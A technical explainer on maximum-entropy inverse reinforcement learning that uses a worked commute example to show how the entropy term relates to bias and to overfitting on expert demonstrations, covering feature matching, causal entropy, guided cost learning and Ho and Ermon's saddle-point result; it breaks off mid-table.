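# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning: how the entropy term affects bias and overfitting to expert data

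## What is learned from demonstrations, and what counts as bias?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a reward for each outcome, and a program searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody can specify that reward. A driver choosing a road weighs time against safety, stress and fuel, but few drivers could say how much weight they give each. Recordings of their trips are easier to get, and IRL infers the weights from them.

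Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem and gave three algorithms for it. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced the maximum-entropy version in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and fitted it to GPS traces covering over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a route-preference model with 360 million parameters, estimated from 110 million Google Maps trips, which they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning.

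Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert's behaviour is as random as the data allow. It does this by adding an entropy term, which favours randomness, to the learning objective. Surveys and tutorials describe the maximum-entropy principle both as a protection against bias and as a source of it, and reconciling these descriptions requires defining some terms.

### A commute as a decision process

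Most IRL methods describe the expert's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A cost c(s,a) assigns a number to each state and action, and a reward is the negative of that number. In the Pittsburgh model of Ziebart and colleagues, the states are more than 300,000 road segments, the actions are about 900,000 transitions at intersections, and the destination is a state where no further costs arise.

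Most of what follows uses an invented commute with two decisions. From home, a driver can take the highway straight to work or a side road to a junction, where a bridge and a tunnel both lead to work. The driver's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Here, the driver takes the highway 60% of the time and the side road 40%, and at the junction chooses the bridge or the tunnel with equal probability.

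The occupancy measure ρ records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

With γ = 0.9, the junction has weight 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, because the driver reaches it on 40% of trips, one step into the trip. The bridge and tunnel get 0.18 each. The expected cost of a policy is the sum of ρ(s,a) × c(s,a) over all pairs. Occupancy measures and policies correspond one to one, a standard result that *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses throughout. Dividing each entry of ρ by the total for its state recovers the policy. At the junction, this gives 0.18 / 0.36 = 0.5 for each route.

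A learner has neither the policy nor its true occupancy measure. It has demonstrations, a finite set of recorded trajectories. Suppose there are ten trips:

| State and road | Policy | True occupancy | Recorded choices | Recorded occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, highway | 0.6 | 0.60 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Home, side road | 0.4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Junction, bridge | 0.5 | 0.18 | 3 | 0.27 |
| Junction, tunnel | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

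The tunnel never appears, which will happen in about 11% of ten-trip samples from this driver.

### Too many costs fit

The inverse problem is to find a cost under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or nearly so, but too many costs qualify. If every road has a cost of zero, all routes cost the same and every policy is optimal, including this driver's. Any other constant has the same effect if the process never ends, since a cost of k per step adds up to k/(1 − γ), or 10k here, whatever the driver does. If the trip ends on arrival, a positive constant slightly favours the highway, because the other routes take two steps, but zero remains neutral. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) credits Ng and Russell with first noticing the difficulty.

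Some of the surplus costs are harmless. For example, doubling every cost changes no decision. Others do change the best policy, but Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they may do so only in states that the demonstrations never reached. These are the troublesome ones, because we can't detect them from the demonstrations.

Human inconsistency makes the reward even harder to infer. In an ordinary decision process, the optimal policy generally picks one best action in each state, so Rawat and Rust note that a policy that mixes actions "cannot be optimal in general". A driver who sometimes uses each of three routes can be exactly optimal only if all three have the same cost, but equal costs cannot explain why the driver prefers the highway. Some early methods resolved the ambiguity by choosing the reward under which the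 expert's choices beat the alternatives by the widest margin, whereas Ziebart and colleagues used entropy.

### Entropy and divergence

Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. For a policy, the relevant quantity is causal entropy, which is the entropy of the action choice at each step, discounted and averaged over the states that the policy reaches. It excludes randomness from the environment, such as a traffic jam. The commuter's choice at home contributes 0.97 bits and the choice at the junction contributes 0.36 × 1 bit, for a total of 1.33 bits.

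Maximum-entropy IRL, in the causal form that most current work uses, models the expert as soft-optimal, meaning that the expert minimises expected cost minus causal entropy weighted by λ. At λ = 0 the problem reduces to minimising expected cost alone, and as λ grows without limit the policy approaches equal probability for every action, as Rawat and Rust show. For values in between, actions with lower expected cost are more probable, but every available action keeps some probability. The model can therefore treat an expert's lapses as random mistakes, which matters when the experts are people.

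The entropy term removes part of the ambiguity. If the cost is zero everywhere, only the most random policy is soft-optimal, whereas without the term any policy would be optimal. Ignoring discounting, the most random policy takes each of the commuter's three routes with probability one third, a case that Ziebart and colleagues illustrate with a small map of the same shape. Zero cost therefore can't explain a driver who takes the highway 60% of the time. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) says the purpose of such terms is to prevent arbitrary constant rewards from rationalising the expert's behaviour.

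*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) notes that the entropy term makes the optimal policy unique for a fixed reward. However, several rewards can still lead to the same policy, as *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes explicit, so choosing among them requires a further rule.

Comparing two distributions takes a second measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

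D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The divergence of P from Q is zero only when the two are identical, and it is not symmetric. The divergence of the 90/10 coin from the fair coin is 0.53 bits, while that of the fair coin from the 90/10 coin is 0.74 bits. The divergence is infinite when Q gives zero probability to something that happens under P, as when a driver sometimes enters the tunnel and the learned policy never does. The 90/10 coin's entropy of 0.47 bits is 1 minus its divergence of 0.53 from the fair coin, and maximising entropy amounts to staying as close as possible to equal probabilities. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) use this link in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to restate the whole method as minimising a divergence.

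### Three things people call bias

Arora and Doshi write that maximum-margin methods "introduce a bias into the learned reward function", and that researchers turned to maximum entropy to get a distribution "while avoiding any bias". Gleave and Toyer write that maximising the Shannon entropy of whole trajectories, environment included, introduces "a bias towards taking actions with uncertain (and possibly risky) outcomes". *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) likewise finds "a bias term due to the stochasticity of the environment" in the original maximum-entropy method and counts it among the main theoretical drawbacks. These statements don't contradict each other, because Arora and Doshi use "bias" in a different sense from the other two sources.

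Arora and Doshi use "least biased" as the physicist E. T. Jaynes did in the 1950s, to mean least committed. Jaynes argued that among all the distributions that agree with the known facts, one should choose the one with the highest entropy, because any other choice assumes something that isn't known. Suppose the only known fact about the commuter is the average mileage per trip, and the bridge and tunnel routes are equally long. Jaynes's rule gives the two routes equal probability, because the mileage is no evidence of a preference for either. The information supports this equal split, but the split may not be accurate.

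Even this modest label may not be deserved. Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), objects that the real assumptions enter earlier, in the choice of which averages to match. An analyst who constrains the entire observed distribution and then maximises entropy generally gets that distribution back, while constraining less assumes that the chosen averages contain everything relevant. Shalizi accepts that this may be a good idea but denies that logic requires it. The objection applies equally to IRL. The entropy principle doesn't determine whether to match total mileage, the number of left turns, or the use of each road separately. Ziebart and colleagues matched 22 counts, covering road type, speed, lanes and turns, a choice that reflected a judgement about what taxi drivers care about.

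Statisticians normally use "bias" to mean a difference between the estimate and the truth that more data does not remove, which is more clearly called systematic error. For example, a second commuter who dislikes heights might pick the tunnel nine times out of ten. A learner that matches only mileage will still predict an even split at the junction, whether it sees ten trips or ten million. This prediction is as uncommitted as Jaynes recommended, but it is wrong by 40 percentage points. The bias toward uncertain outcomes that Gleave and Toyer describe is also a systematic error, because it comes from the objective and would remain with any number of demonstrations.

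In the remaining usage, a method is biased toward the expert data when it is pulled toward the particular demonstrations that were recorded. This is overfitting, in which the method reproduces accidents of the sample and the learned behaviour or cost function fits unseen data less well. From the ten trips above, a learner that matches every road separately will put the highway at 70% and the tunnel at zero, and both figures are accidents. Ho and Ermon warn that in a large environment most state-action pairs never occur in the demonstrations, and exact matching forces the learned policy to avoid them all "simply due to lack of data". Statisticians would call this variance, since a different ten trips would have produced a different error. The typical error in the recorded highway share, measured against the true 60%, also shrinks from about 15 percentage points with ten trips to about 1.5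 with a thousand.

Reducing overfitting often increases systematic error, and the reverse, as the junction example shows. The mileage-only learner correctly infers an even split for the first commuter, who tosses a coin there, even though all three observed crossings used the bridge. The same learner misjudges the commuter who dislikes heights. In both cases, entropy determines whatever the constraints leave open. With a separate constraint for every road, they would leave nothing open.

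### An overfitted policy and an overfitted cost

The usual check for overfitting is to hold back some of the demonstrations and see how well the learned policy predicts them. Ziebart and colleagues trained on 20% of their usable taxi trips and tested on the other 80%, 7,403 trips in all. This kind of test checks the policy only in the conditions under which the experts drove, so the policy can pass even if the cost function behind it is badly wrong.

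Suppose a learner, working from the ten trips, assigns moderate costs to the highway, the side road and the bridge, but an enormous cost to the tunnel, only because no recorded trip went through it. As long as the bridge is open, a policy that follows these costs will produce trips much like the recorded ones. If the city closes the bridge, a planner using the same costs would turn the driver around at the junction and accept almost any detour to avoid the tunnel, even though the real driver uses it without hesitation.

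*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows something similar in a simple simulated task, in which an agent has to reach a goal at the centre of a plane. From four demonstrated trajectories, a maximum-entropy method learned a reward that was high only near the demonstrated states. A useful reward would have risen steadily toward the goal from every direction, but this one gave little guidance to an agent that started elsewhere. Szot and colleagues acknowledge that such rewards are useful for imitating the experts, so a policy can copy the experts well even when the reward is overfitted.

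An overfitted cost function does little harm if the aim is to reproduce the expert in familiar conditions. Behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning of the expert's action in each recorded state, learns no cost function, so only its policy can overfit. But the standard argument for learning a cost function, which Arora and Doshi trace to Russell, is that a small change in the environment can make a policy useless while the preferences behind it still hold. An overfitted cost function loses this advantage because it also fails when the environment changes.

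The entropy term's effects on the policy and on the cost therefore need to be assessed separately. For each, the questions are whether the term makes it fit the chance features of the recorded demonstrations more or less closely, and which errors the term leaves in place no matter how many demonstrations there are.

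## How does maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning find a cost?

Maximum-entropy IRL builds on a method that avoided the ambiguity of costs. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) looked for a policy that performs about as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, without needing to know that reward. They required the policy to match the expert's features. Ziebart and colleagues kept this requirement and used entropy to choose among the policies that meet it.

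### Matching the expert's features

A feature is a measurable property of a state or action, such as the length of a road or whether a car is in the middle lane. If the cost is a weighted sum of features, then a whole trajectory τ costs

c(τ) = θ · f(τ) = θ₁f₁(τ) + θ₂f₂(τ) + …

where f(τ) lists the feature totals along the trajectory and θ lists the weights. The expected cost of a policy then depends only on its average feature totals. Two policies with the same averages have the same expected cost for every θ, including the expert's unknown one. Near-matches are nearly as good. Abbeel and Ng show that if the two lists of averages lie within a distance ε of each other, the policies' performance differs by at most ε, for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

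Their algorithm starts a collection of policies with a random one. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy in the collection by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the collection. It stops when the margin falls to ε. The final policy is a mixture that picks one policy from the collection at random at the start of each trajectory and follows it throughout.

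Abbeel and Ng also bound the number of demonstrations this takes. With 22 features, as in the taxi model, a discount factor of 0.9, and a permitted loss of one tenth of the largest possible total reward, their formula gives about 30,000 trajectories for 95% confidence. This worst-case bound grows only slightly faster than the number of features. It applies only to performance, and Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm does not necessarily recover the expert's reward.

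Different behaviours can also match the same recorded average. Suppose the commuter's highway is 5 miles long, the side road 2, and the bridge and tunnel roads 4 each, so that both routes through the junction are 6 miles long. The ten recorded trips, seven by highway and three by bridge, average 5.3 miles. A driver who always takes the same route averages either 5 or 6 miles, so matching 5.3 requires a mixture that uses the highway for 70% of trips. The other 30% can use the bridge, the tunnel, or any split between the two. Ziebart and colleagues point out that whenever the demonstrated behaviour is less than optimal, matching it requires a mixture, and many different mixtures match.

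### From maximum entropy to exp(−cost)

Their answer in 2008 was to take the most random distribution over trajectories that still matches the features. Writing f̄ for the average feature totals in the demonstrations, the problem is to

maximise −Σ p(τ) log p(τ)

subject to Σ p(τ) f(τ) = f̄ and Σ p(τ) = 1

The standard technique for such problems attaches a multiplier to each constraint. Call the multipliers θ for the features and η for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(τ) is zero:

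−log p(τ) − 1 − θ · f(τ) − η = 0

Solving for p(τ), and choosing η so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

p(τ) = exp(−θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(−θ · f(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′

The exponent is the negative of the trajectory's cost, and the multipliers that enforce the constraints are the cost weights. Trajectories with equal costs are equally probable, and each additional unit of cost divides the probability by e, about 2.7.

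The formula has no λ because the derivation sets λ, the entropy weight, to 1. For other values of λ, the exponent becomes −c(τ)/λ, so doubling both the costs and λ leaves every probability unchanged. Demonstrations therefore cannot determine λ separately from the overall size of the costs. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) sets the weight to 1 "without loss of generality".

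Recent descriptions of the method mostly keep the 2008 form. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) writes the same exponential with rewards in place of costs. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) introduces the method as a search for a distribution over reward functions, which is misleading because the book's formulas define a distribution over trajectories and a single list of weights. Bayesian IRL does infer a distribution over rewards, but Gleave and Toyer describe it as difficult to scale.

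### Why this is a maximum-likelihood fit

The remaining task is to find the weights. Substituting the exponential formula back into the constrained problem leaves a function of θ alone, known as the dual, which the learner minimises:

g(θ) = θ · f̄ + log Z(θ)

The dual is also the average of −log p(τ) over the demonstrations, so minimising it is equivalent to maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. It is also equivalent to minimising the divergence of the demonstrations from the model, which is how *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* states the problem.

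When the features are fixed and their averages must match the sample exactly, the maximum-entropy distribution is the maximum-likelihood distribution of exponential form. Unlike a penalty on model complexity, maximizing entropy therefore does not restrain the fit. A richer list of features lets the distribution follow the sample more closely, which can lead to overfitting.

For deterministic environments the dual is convex, meaning that it has no false minima in which a search could get stuck. Its gradient is simple:

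∂g/∂θ = f̄ − E[f(τ)]

where the expectation is the model's own average under the current weights. If the model drives more miles than the expert did, the cost per mile is too low and should rise. The algorithm is as follows:

1. Average the feature totals over the demonstrations.
2. Start with arbitrary weights, such as zero.
3. Compute how the model behaves under the current weights, and its average feature totals.
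4. Change each weight by a step size times the model's average minus the expert's.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the averages agree.

### One step on the commute

Suppose mileage is the only feature and the initial cost is zero per mile. Each route then has a probability of one third, so the model's average route length is 5.67 miles, compared with 5.3 in the recorded data. With a step size of 1, the new cost per mile is 0 + (5.67 − 5.30) = 0.37. The two longer routes each cost 0.37 more than the highway, so each is exp(−0.37) = 0.69 times as probable.

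| | Cost per mile | Highway | Bridge | Tunnel | Average miles | Log-likelihood per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 5.67 | −1.10 |
| After one step | 0.37 | 42% | 29% | 29% | 5.58 | −0.98 |
| At convergence | 1.54 | 70% | 15% | 15% | 5.30 | −0.82 |

At convergence, the model assigns the tunnel a probability of 15%, although no recorded trip used it. The log-likelihood of −0.82 equals the negative entropy of the 70/15/15 split in nats, as the equivalence between the two problems requires.

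The fitted cost still reflects chance variation in the sample. The commuter's true policy takes the highway 60% of the time and averages 5.4 miles, which would give a cost of 1.10 per mile. Maximising entropy did not prevent one extra highway trip in ten from raising the estimate by 40%.

A second feature that counts tunnel trips makes matters worse. Its recorded average is zero, but the model computes probabilities with an exponential, so the tunnel's probability is never exactly zero. Every step therefore raises the tunnel's cost, and the weight grows without limit, which is one way a learner can arrive at an enormous tunnel cost.

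Ziebart and colleagues anticipated this difficulty, since the averages come from a sample. They cite a result by Dudík and Schapire (2006) that letting the model miss each average by a set amount is equivalent to regularising the cost with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Suppose the tunnel share may miss its recorded value by 5 percentage points, while the mileage must still match. The most random solution uses the full allowance, with the highway at 70%, the bridge at 25% and the tunnel at 5%, and the extra cost of the tunnel is log 5, or 1.61, instead of infinity. The allowance keeps this cost finite, and maximising entropy determines how the model uses the allowance.

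### The causal version

In the exponential formula, the driver chooses a whole trajectory at once. That works on a road map where each turn leads to a known place. But if a traffic jam may appear on the bridge, the driver chooses only the actions, and the environment determines the rest. The 2008 method multiplied the formula by the transition probabilities. This approximation relies on randomness having little effect on behaviour, and it can make risky actions look too attractive.

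Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed the approximation. They held the transition probabilities fixed and maximised causal entropy, in which each action depends only on what the agent has seen so far. Feature matching remained as the constraint. The solution is a policy that the learner computes backward from the end of the task. Stated for costs, and with discounting as in Gleave and Toyer's tutorial, the equations are

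Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = −λ log Σₐ exp(−Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp(−Q(s,a)/λ) / Σₐ′ exp(−Q(s,a′)/λ)

Here Q(s,a) is the cost of taking action a in state s and behaving soft-optimally afterwards, minus λ times the entropy of the later choices. V(s) is the corresponding quantity for state s before the agent chooses an action. The first two lines are the soft Bellman equations, and the third is the softmax rule. In the ordinary Bellman equation, V(s) is the lowest Q(s,a), and the soft V(s) approaches this minimum as λ falls to zero.

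The commute example uses the fitted cost of 1.54 per mile, λ = 1 and no discounting. The calculation starts at the junction, where the bridge and the tunnel each cost 4 × 1.54 = 6.16. The soft value of the junction is 6.16 − log 2 = 5.47, because the entropy term subtracts log 2 for an even choice between two roads. The side road therefore has a Q of 3.08 + 5.47 = 8.55, compared with 7.70 for the highway. Under the softmax rule, this difference of 0.85 gives the highway a 70% probability, as before.

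An older model applied a softmax to each action's ordinary optimal cost, without the credit for future choices. With all costs at zero, it splits the commuter's trips evenly at home and again at the junction, so the three routes get 50%, 25% and 25% of the trips although they are equally good. Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2008 that the older model gives less probability to routes with many branches, and that the best policy may not be the most probable one. On the held-out taxi trips, their model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route actually driven, compared with 77.3% for the older model, 75.3% for a maximum-margin method and 72.4% for a baseline that always predicted the fastest route. The gaps are statistically significant but small, so much of the accuracy comes from the road map and the features.

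To compute the gradient, the learner follows the policy forward from the start, adds up how often the policy reaches each state and action, and calculates the average features from these counts. The gradient is again the difference between the expert's average features and the model's.

### Why the causal form became standard

Gleave and Toyer call the causal version the most popular formulation of IRL. One reason is that, as they prove, it reduces to the 2008 formula when transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed. The 2010 paper also shows that, among predictors that use only information available at the time, the causal-entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log-loss, which penalises assigning low probability to what actually happens. The worst case is taken over all behaviour consistent with the feature averages, so this guarantee may not cover the true behaviour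 if the averages come from a small sample.

The form also suits tasks with no fixed end, because the learner can work with the frequencies of state-action pairs instead of infinitely long trajectories. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, extend it to large populations in which each individual responds to the behaviour of the crowd. They judge performance by its long-run average, without discounting. Discounting normally ensures that repeatedly applying the soft Bellman equations converges to one solution, so they had to modify the transition rule to restore that property. They describe the maximum-entropy policy as the "least biased explanation of the data", but they assume that the learner knows the expert's feature averages exactly, so their optimisation results do not address overfitting to a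 finite sample.

In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues generated five imperfect demonstrations by adding noise to a controller that kept a simulated helicopter hovering. A maximum-margin method did poorly because no cost had an optimal flight whose features matched those of the demonstrations. The causal-entropy method recovered a cost whose optimal controller, under the true cost, performed at least as well as the demonstrations and often better. This result depends on the true cost having the quadratic form that the method assumed.

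Under the likelihood view, the cost also does not have to be a weighted sum of features. It can be a neural network whose parameters the learner adjusts to make the demonstrations more probable. Gleave and Toyer note that the argument from feature matching then no longer applies, although the method appears to work well in practice. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the goal as maximising the log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, and alternates between updating the reward and the policy.

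With random transitions and few demonstrations, maximising the likelihood of the actions is not quite the same as matching the recorded averages. Gleave and Toyer proved that the two agree under the assumption that the environment's outcomes occur in the data at their true frequencies, which a small sample does not ensure. If the commuter met unusually light traffic on the bridge, the recorded averages would reflect that luck, and a learner that matched them would treat it as part of the commuter's preferences. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues sketched a partial remedy that re-estimates the averages by running the learned policy in the model of the environment.

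### The same rule in economics

Economists had arrived at the softmax policy two decades earlier, from a different assumption. In their dynamic discrete choice models, each available action has a cost that an observer can model and a private shock that only the driver sees, such as an errand near the bridge or a wish to avoid the tunnel that day. The driver always takes the action that is best once the shock is included, so the choice looks random only to the observer.

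Rawat and Rust explain that if the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), the probability that an action is best is exactly the softmax of its value. The spread of the shocks corresponds to λ. The expected value of the best option is the same logarithm of a sum that appears in the soft Bellman equations.

In this model, the entropy term equals the average benefit that the driver gets from shocks the observer cannot see. At the junction, where both roads cost the same, the driver takes the road with the more favourable shock. When the spread is 1, the better of two shocks is worth log 2 on average, which is the 0.69 by which the soft value fell below 6.16. Rawat and Rust find this more plausible than the usual IRL reading, in which people directly prefer to randomise, and say it is unclear why anyone should care about the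 entropy of their own policy.

Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, maximum causal entropy IRL and John Rust's nested fixed point algorithm of the 1980s have the same policy and the same gradient. Rust's algorithm has an outer loop that adjusts the weights to raise the likelihood and an inner loop that solves the soft Bellman equations for each trial set of weights.

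The inner loop takes a lot of computation, so economists developed ways around it. The conditional choice probability method, which Hotz and Miller introduced in 1993, first estimates the expert's policy directly from the recorded choices. It then uses that estimate to approximate the future values instead of solving the equations in full. Errors in the recorded frequencies therefore carry over into the estimated reward, and Rawat and Rust describe the method as less efficient than Rust's for that reason. A later variant re-estimates the policy from the fitted reward and repeats the process. If it converges, it reaches the same answer as maximising the likelihood of the choices directly.

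The softmax rule therefore depends on a convenient assumption in both fields. Rawat and Rust note that normally distributed shocks would be just as natural but give no simple formula. Independence over time is another assumption made to simplify computation, and a commuter who avoids the tunnel for a whole week because of one bad experience violates it.

### The sum over all trajectories

Computing the likelihood requires Z, the sum of exp(−cost) over every possible trajectory. The commute has only three trajectories, but a drive through 20 intersections with two exits each has about a million, and one through 50 intersections with three exits each has more than 10²³.

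On a road map, the backward calculation avoids listing every route. It visits each state once per step and reuses the result for all routes that pass through that state. In the deterministic case, V at the starting state equals −log Z, so solving the soft Bellman equations also gives the sum Z. The backward calculation made the taxi model practical, although Ziebart and colleagues also restricted the model to a set of reasonably good routes to save time.

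The shortcut fails when states are continuous. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) taught a simulated robot arm to insert a peg into a hole. The state in this task has 26 dimensions, including joint angles and velocities, so dividing each dimension into only ten values would produce 10²⁶ states. The backward calculation also needs the transition probabilities, which nobody knows in advance for a robot handling unfamiliar objects.

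### Estimating the sum from samples

Finn and colleagues estimated Z from a limited number of trajectories by importance sampling. The learner draws M trajectories from some sampling distribution q, and divides each one's contribution by the probability of drawing it:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

The division compensates for sampling some trajectories more often than others. The estimate can be badly wrong with few samples, but with enough samples it is correct for any q that can produce every trajectory.

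In the commute example, subtracting the highway's five miles from the length of every route changes no probabilities. At the fitted cost, exp(−c) is then 1 for the highway and 0.214 for each of the other two routes, so Z = 1.43. Suppose the sampler takes the highway 90% of the time, the bridge 9% and the tunnel 1%. Ten samples with nine highway trips and one bridge trip give an estimate of 1.24 for Z, which is 13% too low. If a tunnel trip replaces one of the highway trips, it adds 0.214 / 0.01 = 21.4 to the sum, and the estimate jumps to 3.27. Ten samples miss the tunnel about 90% of the time, so the estimate is usually too low and occasionally far too high.

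The error affects the learned cost. With the exact sum, the gradient raises the cost of any route that the model takes more often than the expert does. But if neither the samples nor the demonstrations include the tunnel, the data do not constrain its cost, so it keeps whatever value the neural network gives it.

Samples that miss the expert's own routes are more damaging. If no sample took the highway, the learner can lower the highway's cost indefinitely. This lowers the demonstrations' cost, which improves the objective, but leaves the estimated Z unchanged. The true Z would have risen and cancelled the gain. Finn and colleagues report that with small batches the objective "can become unbounded and frequently does in practice" unless the demonstrations are added to the samples. This extreme fit to the demonstrations comes from sampling error, since lowering the cost indefinitely would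 not improve the exact objective.

The ideal sampler draws trajectories in proportion to exp(−c). Every sample then gives the same estimate of Z, which is 1.43 in the commute example with its fitted 70/15/15 split. But this sampler requires the solution the learner is looking for. Earlier methods used a fixed sampler, either uniform or close to the demonstrations. Guided cost learning instead improves the sampler while learning the cost. The robot collects trajectories with its current policy, the learner uses them to update the cost, and a few steps of reinforcement learning adjust the policy to reduce expected cost minus entropy. The next batch comes from regions that contribute more to Z. Limiting how far the policy can move in each round keeps it from overfitting to poor early estimates of the cost.

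In simulated navigation, reaching and peg insertion, Finn and colleagues found that giving the earlier methods more samples generally did not help, because the samples all came from the same unsuitable distribution. They also tested whether the estimate recovers a known answer, using 40 demonstrations of a point mass moving to a target. The full method came close to both the average path and the spread around it. Without the division by q, it found a similar average path but greatly exaggerated the spread. Without the entropy term in the policy update, it again found the average path, but the spread fell to zero. The entropy term therefore keeps the sampler broad enough to represent the distribution that the method assumes.

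### Restraining the cost itself

Guided cost learning fitted networks with roughly 3,000 to 16,000 parameters using between 20 and 32 simulated demonstrations. Even with a perfect estimate of Z, such a network could assign strange costs between the recorded states. Earlier work had penalised large parameters, but Finn and colleagues considered that often insufficient for neural networks, where some parameters affect the cost far more than others. They instead penalised how the cost changed along each trajectory.

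One regulariser favours a cost that changes at a constant rate over time. It squares the difference between successive changes in cost:

Σ [(c(xₜ₊₁) − c(xₜ)) − (c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁))]²

A cost that runs 5, 4, 3, 2 along a trajectory incurs no penalty, while one that runs 5, 1, 4, 0 incurs a penalty of 98. Jumps like those in the second sequence are often a symptom of overfitting, and they also make it harder for a policy to reach low-cost states.

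The other regulariser applies only to demonstrations of tasks with a goal, and encourages the cost to fall as the expert approaches it:

Σ [max(0, c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁) − 1)]²

Finn and colleagues say the penalty on rising costs is meant to make the cost strictly decrease, but the printed formula is weaker because it penalises only increases of more than 1. In their ablations, this penalty helped in three of four settings. The constant-rate penalty helped in all four, and the arm failed to insert the peg without it. Both penalties rely on assumptions about the task, and the constant-rate penalty would do harm where the true cost changes abruptly, as at the edge of a table.

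The regularisers did not produce a cost that worked everywhere. Finn and colleagues gave a real robot 30 human demonstrations of pouring almonds into a cup, with the cup in a different position each time. When the robot learned the cost and the policy together for a new cup position, it poured an average of 84.7% of the almonds into the cup. When it reused a cost learned earlier to train a policy for a new position, it poured only 34% into the cup. On an easier task, placing a dish in a rack, both approaches succeeded every time. Finn and colleagues concluded that for complex skills the learned cost tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and suggested that practice on the new task supplies information about variation that the demonstrations lack. A later approach, adversarial IRL, replaces importance sampling with a classifier trained to distinguish the expert's actions from the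 policy's.

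## Does the entropy term pull the policy toward the expert data or away from it?

On its own, the entropy term pulls the policy away from the expert data. A learner that only maximised causal entropy would produce the most random policy possible, whatever the expert had done. The fitted cost function pulls the policy back toward the data, because the learner adjusts it until the policy resembles the recorded behaviour. The balance depends on how freely the learner may choose the cost function. In 2016, Ho and Ermon derived a formula for the resulting policy.

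### The policy that a learned cost produces

Their theorem concerns a two-step procedure. IRL first fits a cost to the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning then finds the soft-optimal policy for that cost. With the entropy weight written out, the first step is to

maximise over c: −ψ(c) + min over π of [E_π(c) − λH(π)] − E_E(c)

Here E_π(c) is the expected cost of policy π, E_E(c) is the average cost of the demonstrations, and H(π) is causal entropy. The cost regulariser ψ penalises some cost functions or rules them out. The objective is high when the demonstrations have low cost and every other policy has high cost. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) still uses this objective, with a cost that depends on two successive states because the learner cannot observe the expert's actions.

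The theorem states that the second step returns the policy that solves

minimise over π: −λH(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E)

where ρ_π is the policy's occupancy measure and ρ_E is the expert's, which in practice means the recorded one. The cost no longer appears. Its place is taken by ψ*, the convex conjugate of ψ:

ψ*(x) = max over c of [Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) − ψ(c)]

For each candidate cost function, the sum measures how much higher the policy's cost is than the demonstrations'. The conjugate ψ* is the largest value this gap can take after subtracting the penalty ψ assigns to the cost function. The same mismatch between the policy and the demonstrations therefore gives a larger ψ* when ψ penalizes cost functions lightly, because some cost function will magnify even a small mismatch.

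The derivation is short. Expected cost is a sum over the occupancy measure, so the whole objective of the first step is one expression, which the learner maximises over costs and minimises over policies:

−λH(π) + Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) c − ψ(c)

The expression is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the cost, so swapping the maximum and minimum does not change its value. Maximising over c first gives ψ* by definition, which leaves the formula in the theorem. Ho and Ermon describe the solution as a saddle point, where IRL finds the cost coordinate and reinforcement learning then finds the policy coordinate. The reinforcement learning step has a unique answer because causal entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy measure.

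Different regularisers lead to very different penalties on the mismatch:

| Rule for the cost | Penalty on the mismatch |
|---|---|
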